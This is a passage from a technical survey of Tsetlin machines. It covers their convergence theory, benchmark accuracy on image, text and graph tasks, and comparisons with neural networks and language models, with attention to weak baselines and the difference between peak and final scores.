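Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, extended the convergence proofs to AND and OR. Only one input pattern makes AND true, so any clause converges to "x1 AND x2" even without a voting margin. To prove this, they held the counters for x1 and NOT x1 fixed and worked out which way the counters for x2 and NOT x2 move in each of 128 cases, then did the same for x1. Only the correct clause stays unchanged in every case.

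For OR, the machine needs only 2T clauses, rather than T for each of the three inputs with the answer "yes" (01, 10 and 11), because the clause "x1" covers both 10 and 11. Nothing changes this clause, since it makes no mistake in OR. In XOR, it would fire wrongly on 11, and Type II feedback would add NOT x2 to it.

As a result, many different sets of clauses are absorbing. In one experiment with seven clauses and T = 3, the machine stopped changing after a few passes through the data. It had learned "x1" twice, "x2" twice, and one copy each of "x1 AND x2", "x1 AND NOT x2" and "NOT x1 AND x2". The votes are correct, but someone who read "x1 AND NOT x2" on its own would think x2 had to be false. With T = 4, which is more than half the number of clauses, the machine never stopped changing. In the run that the paper plots, at least two clauses still matched each "yes" input.

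Irrelevant features do not prevent convergence, but they can stay in the clauses. Zhang and colleagues trained five clauses on "x1 AND x2", with x3 as a third, random feature. Two clauses became "x1 AND x2 AND x3" and two became "x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3". Together they vote correctly whatever x3 is, but each one makes x3 look relevant. A machine with only one clause learned "x1 AND x2". The 2026 paper therefore suggests limiting the number or length of clauses where transparency is essential.

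Wrong labels prevent convergence. If some examples of 11 carry the label "no", Type II feedback keeps adding false literals to the correct clause for AND, and Type I feedback keeps removing them. The machine can still be right most of the time. With 5% of those labels wrong, most runs ended with at least two correct clauses out of seven, enough to meet the experiment's threshold of two votes. How close a machine stays to the right answer under such noise is an open problem. This case matters most in practice because most real datasets contain some wrong or contradictory labels.

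### More than two features

Checking every combination of counters quickly becomes impossible as features are added, so the 2026 paper groups clauses by what they match. If only one input has the answer "yes", a clause can match it exactly, match it with some literals missing, or fail to match it. Feedback changes the last two kinds of clause but not the first, so every clause converges to the exact match.

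When there are several "yes" inputs, the paper's theorem requires that T be at most m/e, where m is the number of clauses and e is the number of "clusters", groups of "yes" inputs that have a 1 in common. Three-bit parity is a counterexample. Its odd inputs are 100, 010, 001 and 111, which form three clusters because 111 shares a 1 with 100. By the theorem, three clauses with T = 1 should be able to learn the function, but it takes four. The condition should instead count the clauses needed to cover every "yes" input without matching any "no" input. The proof also shows only that the machine can leave every wrong state, but convergence requires a route from each wrong state to a correct one, which the proof doesn't trace.

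In *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Automaton Based Algorithms* (2025), Belaid, Sharma and colleagues simplified the machine so that feedback to each counter no longer depends on whether the clause fires. This let them analyse each counter separately and prove that a clause converges to any target AND of literals, given all 2^n inputs as training data. In tests with eight features, the method found almost all of 100 random targets within 1,000 passes. They state that the result does not imply that the original Tsetlin machine converges.

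### What remains unproved, and how neural networks compare

None of these theorems limits how long training takes. They guarantee success given infinite time, and experiments with two features can't show how the time grows with hundreds. They also leave out negative clauses, clause weights and competition between classes, all of which are common in practice. (Software can prove facts about a trained machine's clauses, but that is a check on one finished model.)

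There is reason to doubt that a fast, general guarantee is possible. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988, assuming a widely believed conjecture about hard problems, that no efficient algorithm can always find two clauses that approximate the true rule, even when that rule is an OR of just two clauses. Their theorem doesn't apply to a learner that may use extra clauses, as a Tsetlin machine may. But for ORs of many clauses, the best algorithms that Basu and colleagues cite fit a polynomial to the data, which takes time that grows roughly as n^d, where d is the polynomial's degree. In the worst case, d rises with n.

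Neural networks face similar obstacles. Finding the best weights is hard even for very small networks, and gradient descent has trouble learning the parity of many bits, although a small network can compute it. Neural network theory is further along in one respect, because researchers have proved that gradient descent brings the training error of extremely wide networks close to zero within a stated number of steps, though practical networks are rarely that wide. The Tsetlin machine theorems are more precise about the outcome, since they specify the formulas on which training can end, but they cover much smaller problems.

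Convergence also does not guarantee that a machine will classify new cases correctly. A machine that has memorised its training data, with T clauses for each example of the class and every feature in every clause, meets the conditions for an absorbing state, as does one that has found the underlying rule.

A standard statistical bound says that if a learner chooses among M possible models using E examples, its error rate on new cases is unlikely to exceed its training error rate by much more than √(ln M / (2E)). A machine with 10 clauses and 20 features makes 400 include-or-exclude decisions, so M is 2^400, and with 10,000 examples the bound is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The digit classifier with 31 million automata has 60,000 training images, which gives a bound of about 13. This guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Simple bounds like this are just as uninformative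 for large neural networks, so for both kinds of model the evidence about accuracy on new cases has to come from tests.

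## Image benchmarks

Images are harder to classify accurately than most tabular records because a single pixel means little by itself. Among the standard test sets, MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) each have 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 classes. Neural networks classify the three greyscale sets easily, so the colour sets are more useful for comparing them with Tsetlin machines.

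### Turning pixels into true/false features

A grey pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Thresholding reduces each number to one bit, which loses most of the colour. A fixed threshold works for ink on paper, but in a photograph a shadow can push a whole region below it. Adaptive thresholding compares each pixel with the average brightness around it.

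A thermometer code keeps more information by comparing the same number with several thresholds. With thresholds of 51, 102, 153 and 204, a red value of 120 exceeds only the first two, so its code is 1, 1, 0, 0. A clause that includes "above 102" and "not above 153" accepts only red values from 103 to 153, and a clause that includes neither accepts any red value. Tsetlin machine experiments often use eight thresholds, which give 24 features and 48 literals for each colour pixel.

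Other methods first compute features from the image. Canny edge detection smooths the image, finds where brightness changes sharply, and marks those pixels as true. It keeps a faint edge only if it connects to a strong one. A histogram of oriented gradients divides the image into cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each direction. Every value of at least 0.1 then counts as true.

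Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, tested seven such methods on CIFAR-10. With 2,000 clauses, a machine using edges as input classified 48.7% of the test images correctly, and one using colour thermometers classified 64.6% correctly. The window sizes and settings also differed, but the choice of input bits clearly matters a great deal.

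### Clauses that match anywhere in the picture

A non-convolutional clause tests fixed pixels, so it may stop matching a digit that moves two pixels to the left. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with convolution, a technique borrowed from neural networks. A convolutional clause describes a small window, and the machine tries it at every position in the image. A 10-by-10-pixel window, for example, has 19 × 19 = 361 positions in a 28-by-28 image. The clause's output is an OR over these 361 patches, so it casts the same vote whether it matches one patch or many.

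Some patterns matter only in certain places, so each patch also includes its coordinates in thermometer code as extra features. With seven possible columns, numbered 0 to 6, six bits record whether the column is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. A clause that includes "at least 4" can match only in columns 4, 5 and 6, and adding "not at least 6" narrows this to 4 and 5. In the 2019 paper, one clause for the digit 0 describes part of a curve and matches only in columns 1 to 6 and rows 6 to 8, near the upper left.

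Training uses the same two types of feedback as before. If a clause matches several patches, the machine picks one of them at random and updates the counters from that patch alone. The random choice helps spread the clauses over different parts of the image.

Convolution roughly halved the error on two of the three grey sets:

| Test set | Flat clauses | Convolutional clauses |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.57% | 99.33% |
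| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 92.03% | 96.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.09% | 91.18% |

The convolutional scores are averages over the last 100 of 250 training rounds, with 8,000 clauses per class and one bit per pixel. With only 250 clauses per class, accuracy was still 98.82% on MNIST but fell to 92.75% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, where some characters have several quite different written forms. A simple convolutional neural network scored 99.06%, 95.12% and 90.7% on the three sets, slightly below the 8,000-clause Tsetlin machine on each. Larger networks of the period did better than both.

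### The six-library comparison

The most careful recent measurements come from the November 2026 comparison by Thambawita and colleagues. To avoid choosing tests that suited their own library, they used only experiments that the existing libraries had published. They registered the plan in advance, converted each dataset to bits once so that every library read the same input, and kept the published settings without tuning. They used the accuracy from the final training round.

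On MNIST, flat clauses reached 97.9% to 98.2% accuracy in five of the libraries and in the new library's default mode. Convolutional clauses reached 98.9% to 99.1% in the libraries that support them. On Fashion-MNIST, two libraries reached 90.0% and 90.1%, and an older one averaged 88.4%, with large differences between runs. The comparison included no neural networks. These figures agree well with the 2019 paper, which reported 99.22% on MNIST and 89.89% on Fashion-MNIST, also using 2,000 clauses per class. This shows that the scores don't depend on one piece of software, but it is not an independent replication because Granmo is an author of both papers.

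### Peak accuracy and final accuracy

A Tsetlin machine's test accuracy varies between training rounds because its clauses keep changing. *Peak accuracy* is the highest score from any round. It overstates the model's performance because the highest score is partly luck, and finding it requires the test labels, which nobody has for new cases. *Final accuracy* is the score when training stops.

The difference between peak and average accuracy is often small. In the 2019 paper, the convolutional machine peaked at 91.50% on Fashion-MNIST and averaged 91.18% over its last 100 rounds. Still, this 0.32-point gap is as large as some of the improvements reported in Tsetlin machine papers.

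The gap between peak and final accuracy is sometimes very large. In the six-library comparison, green-tsetlin, using weighted clauses, reached 97.5% on MNIST by the sixth round but finished at 10.49%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Its peak was almost as good as the other libraries' results. Its own training program normally goes back to the best round, but the protocol switched this feature off. Thambawita and colleagues note that, unlike the other libraries in the test, green-tsetlin also starts its counters in random states and shares its clauses between classes.

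That case also shows why scoring the final round can be too harsh, since a sensible user would not deploy the collapsed model. The usual solution is to hold back some labelled images from training, keep the model from the round that does best on them, and only then use the test set. Thambawita and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on MNIST with 10,000 held-back images. For convolutional machines, using the final round's model instead changed no score by more than 0.19 points. Flat machines lost up to 1.72 points, and much more when the library updated its counters only after every 1,024 images.

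Longer training can also make a Tsetlin machine worse on its own training data, whereas in ordinary overfitting, a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new cases. In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) trained machines to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Under the standard feedback rule, performance peaked within the first few rounds and then fell on both the training and test images.

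### Colour photographs and composites

Progress on CIFAR-10 has come from several designs, and the papers measure accuracy in different ways:

| Year | Design | Accuracy | Which score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | One convolutional machine | 60.7% | on a modified version of CIFAR-10 |
| 2023 | One machine, 60,000 clauses, with drop clause | 75.1% | peak |
| 2023 | Composite of four machines, 2,000 clauses each | 75.1% | after 100 rounds |
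| 2024 | Composite of 22 machines, 64,000 clauses each | 82.8% | mean of last 25 rounds |
| 2026 | One convolutional machine | 66.42% | mean of last five rounds |
| 2026 | One graph machine | 70.28% | mean of last five rounds |

The 2020 score, which later papers round to 61%, comes from a master's thesis at Agder. In 2023, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues improved on it in *Drop Clause* by switching off a random half of the clauses in each training round. The remaining clauses have to compensate for the missing ones, which discourages the machine from learning the same pattern many times. The same machine reached 69.3% without this change. On CIFAR-100, dropping clauses raised accuracy from 35.5% to 45.2%.

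A composite combines several machines that each read the image through a different Booleanisation. *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023) trains the members separately and combines them only when they classify. Their vote sums can be on very different scales, so the composite divides each member's sums by the difference between its largest and smallest sums over the whole set of images, then adds the results for each class.

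In an invented example with two members, the first member's sums span a range of 1,000, and it gives a photograph 300 for "cat" and 100 for "dog". The second member's sums span a range of 200, and it gives the same photograph 20 for "cat" and 90 for "dog".

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First machine, divided by 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second machine, divided by 200 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.55 |

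The composite outputs "dog". The first machine's raw sums are larger, but the second favours its answer more strongly relative to its own range.

Combining Tsetlin machines helps only if the members are confident about different images. Granmo looked at the photographs that two of his machines classified with the most and least confidence. The machine that used adaptive thresholds did well on large shapes and badly on colour texture, and the one that used colour thermometers did the opposite. The four members scored between 57.0% and 63.5% on CIFAR-10 individually, and 75.1% together. On CIFAR-100 the best member scored 43.4% and the composite 52.2%, apparently the highest published score for a Tsetlin machine on that set. On Fashion-MNIST the composite raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.0%.

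Grønningsæter and colleagues extended this to 22 machines. They used their seven Booleanisations with several window sizes, and trained each version with and without mirror images of the photographs. The composite scored 82.8%. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (Helin, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) still reported this as the record in July 2025, and no higher score seems to have appeared since. The same paper reports 60% to 70% for a single convolutional machine, depending on its size, though the best of the 22 reached 75.4% with 64,000 clauses. The full composite contains at least 1.4 million clauses.

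The graph machine in the table is designed to take a set of connected items as its input, but in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, Granmo and colleagues left out all the connections for this experiment, so each image was a collection of separate patches. They expected the graph machine to behave like a convolutional machine, and it did slightly worse on MNIST (98.42% against 98.93%) and Fashion-MNIST (89.49% against 91.05%). On CIFAR-10 it scored almost four points higher. It received both adaptive thresholds and colour thermometers there, while the convolutional machine received only the thresholds, and they attribute the gain to this extra view of the image.

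### Clauses that can partly match

An ordinary clause casts no vote if a single literal is false. Hnilov (2025), in *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine*, lets it vote with less force instead. The user sets a limit on how many literals may fail. A clause starts with a number of votes equal to this limit, or to its number of literals if that is smaller, and loses one vote for each false literal, down to a minimum of zero:

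vote = the smaller of (number of literals, limit) − number of false literals

With a limit of 50, a clause of 100 literals starts with 50 votes and loses one for each false literal. If 15 literals are false, it casts 35 votes. If 80 are false, it casts none. A clause with 20 literals starts with 20 votes, so ten false literals leave it with 10. When the limit is 1, a clause with any false literal casts no votes, as in the ordinary Tsetlin machine.

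A fuzzy clause can therefore stand in for many strict ones that differ in a few pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, Hnilov reports these scores after 1,000 rounds:

| Clauses per class | Most literals allowed in a clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 92.18% |
| 20 | 200 | 93.19% |
| 8,000, with altered copies of the training images | 30 | 94.68% |

The last figure is the highest for any Tsetlin machine on this dataset. The altered copies are flipped, slightly rotated or zoomed versions of the training images. The smallest model has very few clauses, but they can be extremely long, so its clause count makes it look more compact than it is.

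Partial matching also makes a clause resemble a rectified linear unit, the most common building block of neural networks. A fuzzy clause counts its true literals, subtracts a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. A rectified linear unit does the same calculation, but its weights are adjustable, while those in a fuzzy clause are limited to 1, 0 or −1. The fuzzy machine still learns by moving counters instead of following gradients, but its clauses are no longer AND-rules, which affects whether people can read them.

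### Larger pictures

In 2019, Granmo and colleagues named ImageNet, the standard large test for image classifiers, as a future goal. It contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and no one appears to have published a Tsetlin machine result on it. The closest attempts use CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat".

In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) shrank the faces to 64 by 64 pixels and chose seven attributes that each appeared in a reasonable share of the photographs. A machine with 25,000 clauses averaged 86.50% accuracy, compared with 88.82% for ResNet50, a standard neural network, on the same data. This is one of the few direct comparisons with a deep network on colour images. The gap is small,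 but the task is easier than ImageNet because the faces are aligned, so a mouth is always in about the same place.

Rare attributes are harder to detect. In their 2026 paper, Shende and colleagues used all 40 attributes and measured F1, a score that falls when a model misses an attribute or reports one that is absent. The standard machine averaged 55.2%. They then replaced the voting margin with an explicit loss function like those of neural networks. The new rule calculates how the loss would change if a clause's output were flipped, and gives more feedback to the clauses that affect it most. The clause weights follow the gradient of the loss, so this version is no longer gradient-free. With a loss function designed for rare labels, the average F1 rose to 63.9%. For baldness, present in 2.3% of the photographs, it rose from 30.0% to 57.4%.

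### The gap to neural networks

At high accuracy, percentages hide large differences. A model that is right 99% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as one that is right 99.5% of the time. The ratio of error rates makes this visible:

| Test set | Tsetlin machine | Neural network | Tsetlin errors for each neural-network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, seven attributes | 86.50% | 88.82% | 1.2 |
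| Fashion-MNIST | 94.68% | 96.35% | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 99.33% | 99.60% | 1.7 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 96.08% | 98.90% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.2% | 94.55% | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 34 |

Granmo and colleagues listed the neural scores for MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST in 2019, and both come from a combination of two kinds of network. The Fashion-MNIST score comes from a 2017 wide residual network. Hnilov says his machine outperforms complex networks such as Inception-v3 on this set, but the residual network is more accurate than both. Apart from the CelebA score, all the neural results date from 2020 or earlier, so the table probably understates the gap.

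The two CIFAR scores come from the Vision Transformer, a network with 632 million parameters that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. (Grønningsæter and colleagues give its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 99.9%, which would make the ratio 172, but its developers reported 99.5%.) The network was first trained on about 300 million other labelled photographs, whereas the Tsetlin machines were trained only on the CIFAR training images, so part of the gap is due to data. There is no established way to train a Tsetlin machine on a huge collection of images and then adapt it to a small one, which is how much of modern image recognition works.

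Removing that advantage does not close the gap. Sharma and colleagues list accuracies of 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.52% on CIFAR-100 for Maxout, a neural network from 2013. The best composites make about 1.3 times as many errors as Maxout on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 times as many on CIFAR-100, so Tsetlin machines are somewhat behind the neural networks of 2013 on small colour photographs.

### Hand-designed features or learned clauses

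Neural networks learn their own edge and texture detectors from pixels. Most of the best Tsetlin machines use some detectors designed by people, so part of their accuracy comes from that design work. The CIFAR-10 experiments allow a rough estimate of how much.

Adding clauses improves accuracy, but slowly. In tests by Grønningsæter and colleagues, going from 2,000 to 64,000 clauses raised the best colour-thermometer machine from 64.5% to 75.4%. Combining views was more effective. Together, 22 machines with 2,000 clauses each reached 79.5%, with fewer clauses in total (44,000) than the single large machine. Making each of the 22 machines 32 times larger added only 3.3 points.

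Some of that gain comes from averaging several models rather than from better features, since averaging usually helps even when the models are alike. Granmo's smaller composite gives a rough indication of how much each contributes. His thresholding machine and a colour-thermometer machine scored 68.6% together. Adding a second colour-thermometer machine, identical except for a slightly larger window, raised this by 3.1 points to 71.7%. Adding the gradient machine, which uses quite different features, raised it by another 3.4 points to 75.1%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the second colour-thermometer machine added 0.7 points and the gradient machine added 1.9.

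Improving the learning method can also raise accuracy when the features stay the same. With adaptive thresholds alone, drop clause added almost six points on CIFAR-10 and almost ten on CIFAR-100. There is less to gain on the easier datasets. When Shende and colleagues replaced the feedback rule and kept the features and number of clauses fixed, accuracy rose by 0.17 points on Fashion-MNIST and fell by 0.20 on MNIST.

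Hnilov ran the Fashion-MNIST images through fixed edge detectors of three sizes before converting them to bits for the fuzzy machine. The effects of the edge detectors and the machine's partial matching therefore can't be separated in his scores. Running a strict machine on the same bits would show how much the partial matching adds.

The most useful missing experiment would train 22 copies of another simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the same features and combine them in the same way. In the closest comparison, by Sharma and colleagues, a plain convolutional Tsetlin machine scored 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, scored 48.7%. This suggests the clauses contribute a good deal, but Sharma and colleagues tuned their own machine and ran the random forest at its default settings.

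## Text, sequence and graph benchmarks

A Tsetlin machine takes as input a fixed list of true/false features, but texts vary in length and a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Most text experiments therefore use a *bag of words*, which has one feature for each word in a chosen vocabulary, set to true if the word occurs anywhere in the text. "The actor was brilliant" becomes the set {actor, brilliant, the, was}, and a clause such as "actor AND brilliant AND NOT awful" is true for it.

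### What a bag of words leaves out

A bag of words discards word order. "The plot was good, not dull" and "The plot was dull, not good" contain the same words, so no clause can distinguish them. Adding short runs of words as features restores some of this information. Only the first sentence, for example, contains the pair "not dull". Thambawita and colleagues included word pairs in their film-review benchmark, and Hnilov used runs of up to four words. Most longer runs are too rare to learn from.

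The bag of words also discards similarity of meaning. The machine treats "superb" as no closer to "brilliant" than to "Tuesday", so it has to learn each word separately, and it can't use words outside its vocabulary. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) give the example of the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." The machine misclassifies it because "crazy" and "twisted" are too rare to be in the vocabulary, which leaves little beyond "ride" and "ending".

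Negations cause a less obvious problem. Any one text contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so almost every literal of the form "NOT zebra" is true. Adding such a literal to a clause removes hardly any of the clause's matches, so clauses tend to fill up with negations of absent words. Several of the designs below avoid this by allowing no negations.

### Word vectors made of clauses

Neural networks usually represent similarity between words with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. In *Tsetlin Machine Embedding*, Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues (2023) built such lists from clauses.

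Their machine learns to predict whether a word occurs in a text from the other words in it. The whole vocabulary shares a pool of 600 clauses, and each clause has a whole-number weight for every word. To train the weights for "coffee", the program merges 25 random texts, either all with "coffee" or all without it, into one bag of words. It hides "coffee" and gives the clauses Type I or Type II feedback on the prediction. Merging texts makes rare but informative words such as "cup" appear more often.

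After training, a word's embedding is its row of 600 weights, with the negative ones set to zero. At most a tenth of the clauses count towards any one word. "Heart" and "surgery" share the clauses "went AND hospital" and "old AND disease AND patient". Only "heart" has "woman AND love", and only "surgery" has "injury AND game AND racing".

One test of an embedding is whether it ranks pairs of words by similarity in the same order as people do. Averaged over six sets of pairs, the correlation with human rankings was 0.52 for the clause embedding and 0.54 to 0.58 for three standard neural embeddings (FastText, GloVe and Word2Vec) trained on the same text. The clause embedding did worst on SimLex-999, where it scored 0.14 and the others scored 0.23 to 0.26. SimLex-999 separates similarity from association (a cup is associated with coffee but is not like it), so this weakness is to be expected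 from clauses that record which words appear in the same text. Bhattarai and colleagues put more weight on the cosine between the human and predicted scores, where their embedding comes second with 0.89, but this is weak evidence of agreement with people because any two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine.

They also fed the embeddings to a text classifier. The clause embedding beat GloVe on three of six datasets and lost on the other three, by at most 1.2 points either way, although its training text lacked about a fifth of the words it needed. The abstract's claim to outperform GloVe on six tasks holds only for a hybrid that uses GloVe vectors for the missing words. The classifier was not readable even with readable word vectors, because it was a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes text in both directions.

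Two later designs, *Omni TM-AE* (2025) and *FastOmniTMAE* (2026), take the vectors directly from the counters' states. Each word still has a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverside or a lender.

### Keywords borrowed from a language model

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a word's vector afresh for each context. It can also supply a vector for a whole text. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, transfer some of this knowledge to a Tsetlin machine in the form of keywords. Their method, published in June 2026, has four steps:

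1. BERT turns unlabelled news articles into vectors, and a standard algorithm groups nearby vectors into 200 clusters.
2. A Tsetlin machine without negations learns to predict each article's cluster from its words.
3. For each cluster, the program keeps about 20 words whose counters lie deepest on the "include" side.
4. BERT assigns each labelled text to a cluster, the program adds that cluster's keywords to the text's bag, and an ordinary Tsetlin machine trains on the result.

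A sentence about a soccer team's victory, for instance, gains the words "basketball", "winning" and "olympic". A clause can then fire on "basketball" even though the original sentence doesn't contain it. Classifying a new text also requires BERT to choose its cluster.

| Dataset | Plain Tsetlin machine | With BERT-large clusters | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 88.34% | 94.80% | 95.71% |
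| New York Times (9 topics) | 88.50% | 93.72% | 94.82% |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 98.20% | 99.10% | 99.38% |
| R8 (8 Reuters topics) | 96.16% | 97.92% | 98.28% |
| R52 (52 Reuters topics) | 84.62% | 95.27% | 94.32% |

Adding the keywords removes more than half of the plain Tsetlin machine's errors on AG News and about two-thirds on R52, where the machine with keywords scores higher than BERT. The comparison may be unfair to the Tsetlin machine, because BERT's scores on AG News and DBpedia come from a 2019 paper that used the full training sets of 120,000 and 560,000 texts, whereas Gao and colleagues list 30,000 training texts for each.

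Other details make the figures less reliable. Accuracy depends a good deal on the number of clusters. On AG News, it was 92.52% with 50 clusters and 90.82% with 500. The paper lists only training and test sets, so the choice of 200 clusters may have relied on test scores. It also reports the same margin of error for a given model on all five datasets, which is unlikely if each was measured separately. All five datasets involve classifying text by topic, and a few words are often enough to identify the topic.

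In the April 2026 paper with the "crazy ride" example, Gao and colleagues used a language model only in advance, so the system classifies texts without running one. GPT-4o listed possible reasons for each label, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 short texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine without negations learned keywords from these texts and then added those keywords to real texts.

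This version came within about two points of BERT on topic classification and film reviews. On SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, it scored 85.24% compared with BERT's 94.00%. A single sentence has few words to count, and its sentiment often depends on how those words combine.

Adding keywords doesn't capture negation, as one of the paper's own successful examples shows. The sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" comes from a set of biomedical abstracts. The system adds "immune" and "suppression" to the sentence's bag of words, which triggers the clause "immune AND suppression", and so it labels the sentence as immune evasion. That may be right for a dataset that labels texts by topic, but a task that depended on the finding would have to account for the "no".

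### Clauses that pass messages

In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, Granmo and colleagues introduced the graph machine, which handles order directly. Its input is a graph, a set of nodes with labelled connections between them. The nodes might be words, letters of a genome, or customers and products.

Each clause in this machine has one component per layer, and the user sets the number of layers before training. The lowest layer's component tests a node's properties. Each matching node sends its neighbours a message marked with the type of connection it travels along. The next layer's component tests which messages a node has received. The clause matches at a node only if all its components do, and it votes if it matches at any node.

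The paper's teaching example is to detect three consecutive As in a sequence of five letters. Each letter is a node, connected to the letters on its left and right. One clause with two components is enough:

- lowest layer: the letter is A
- next layer: a message has arrived from the left AND a message has arrived from the right

On the sequence BAAAE, it works as follows:

| Position | Letter | Sends a message? | Messages received | Clause matches? |
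|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | no | from the right | no |
| 2 | A | yes | from the right | no |
| 3 | A | yes | from the left and the right | yes |
| 4 | A | yes | from the left | no |
| 5 | E | no | from the left | no |

The clause fires only if both components match at the same node, and here both match at the middle A. In AABAA, the B receives messages from both sides, but it is not an A, so the clause does not fire.

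A flat machine would need three clauses for this task, one for each place where the run of As can start, and more for a longer sequence. A single convolutional clause with a three-letter window could also do it. The graph machine is more general because it can connect items that are not adjacent. In the text experiments, every word is connected to every other by a link labelled with distance and direction, such as "two words to the right". A clause can therefore test whether "not" comes just before "good".

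Each layer lets information travel one connection further. It also makes a clause harder to follow, because a condition in an upper layer refers to whatever the component in the lower layer matched elsewhere in the graph.

To handle graphs of any size, the machine stores properties and messages in fixed-length rows of bits called hypervectors. Each symbol has a few positions in the row, and two symbols can collide if the row is too short. Granmo and colleagues tested this by having the machine learn whether the sum of two numbers was even. With the longest message rows, 1,000 clauses gave better accuracy than 2,000, possibly because the extra clauses' messages collided.

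### Film reviews and the choice of baseline

The IMDb film reviews are the most common text benchmark for Tsetlin machines, and the published scores vary with the settings and with which training round counts:

| Model | IMDb accuracy | Which score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain machine, graph paper | 84.60% | baseline |
| Graph machine, one layer | 86.43% | main result |
| Graph machine, two layers | 88.15% | main result |
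| Graph neural network, graph paper | 89.19% | baseline |
| Weighted clauses, two libraries in the six-library comparison | 88.29% and 88.39% | final round, mean of five runs |
| One fuzzy clause per class | 90.15% | median of the peaks of 20 runs |
| Plain machine, April 2026 keyword paper | 90.62% | copied from earlier work |
| With keywords from GPT-4o | 92.10% | mean of five runs |
| BERT, April 2026 keyword paper | 93.46% | copied from earlier work |

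In the graph paper, two layers beat a plain machine by about 3.5 points, but the plain baseline is too weak for this to be good evidence for message passing. Ordinary weighted clauses reach about 88.3% in the six-library comparison, with 10,000 clauses per class and word pairs among the features, and the graph machine does not beat that figure. The 1.7-point gain from one layer to two is fairer evidence for nesting, but the spread between runs was about 2 points.

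The results on two other sets of opinions are just as mixed:

| Dataset | Graph machine, two layers | Graph neural network | Plain Tsetlin machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 85.24% | 84.16% | 86.69% |
| MPQA phrases | 81.77% | 83.73% | 70.06% |

On Yelp, the plain machine beat both graph models. On MPQA, a set of short phrases from news articles, it trailed by more than 11 points, but this baseline also looks poor. About 69% of the phrases in the usual version of MPQA are negative, so always answering "negative" would do almost as well. In *Baselines and Bigrams* (2012), Sida Wang and Christopher Manning reported about 86% on MPQA for simple linear classifiers using only words and word pairs. If the versions of the data are comparable, those classifiers beat all three models in the table.

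The same paper helps interpret Hnilov's result. Hnilov's model uses one fuzzy clause per class, which saves a lot of memory, since the counters fit in 50 kilobytes. But each clause can hold about 64 literals, and with the limit Hnilov chose, its vote is the number of its literals that are true. The model is therefore two checklists of words and phrases, one for each opinion, and it outputs the opinion with more items checked. This is nearly a linear classifier, and Wang and Manning's best linear classifier reached 91.2% on IMDb.

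The 90.15% is also a median of peak scores over 1,000 rounds. With about 50 strict weighted clauses per class, the median peak on the same features was 90.18%. Final scores may not be much lower than the peaks, because a larger fuzzy model with 200 clauses per class still scored 90.68% after its last round. A version with a voting margin ten times larger peaked at 91.80% in round 15 and then overfitted.

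Baselines copied from other papers can also be mislabelled. The April keyword paper reports a gain of 9.63 points over the plain Tsetlin machine on SST-2. It lists the plain machine at 75.61% and a GloVe-assisted version at 76.38%, the same scores that Bhattarai and colleagues published for BiLSTM networks using clause embeddings and GloVe embeddings. If the scores came from there, neither baseline is a Tsetlin machine classifier, and the size of the gain on SST-2 is unknown. The two keyword papers also disagree on fastText scores. The April paper's figures for R8 and R52 appear under DBpedia and R8 in the June paper, perhaps because someone shifted a column.

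### Language models after BERT

BERT is an old baseline. XLNet, a language model from 2019, reached 96.8% accuracy on IMDb and 97% on SST-2. The best Tsetlin machines discussed above reached 92.1% and 85.2%, so they made about two and a half times as many errors on IMDb and five times as many on SST-2. Developers of current language models seldom report results on these tests, because models from around 2019 were already close to the highest accuracy that the wrong and ambiguous labels allow.

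Accuracy on these datasets therefore understates how far ahead language models now are. A current model can sort reviews by sentiment from a one-sentence instruction, without labelled examples, and can also translate them or answer questions about them. A Tsetlin machine needs a labelled training set for every task. Its best text scores also depend on a language model to supply the keywords, so they partly measure how much of that model's knowledge fits into a list of words.

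For a narrow task with plenty of labelled text, such as routing news articles by topic, the difference in accuracy is about a point and may not matter. The difference matters more when the correct label depends on phrasing, as the nine-point gap on SST-2 suggests.

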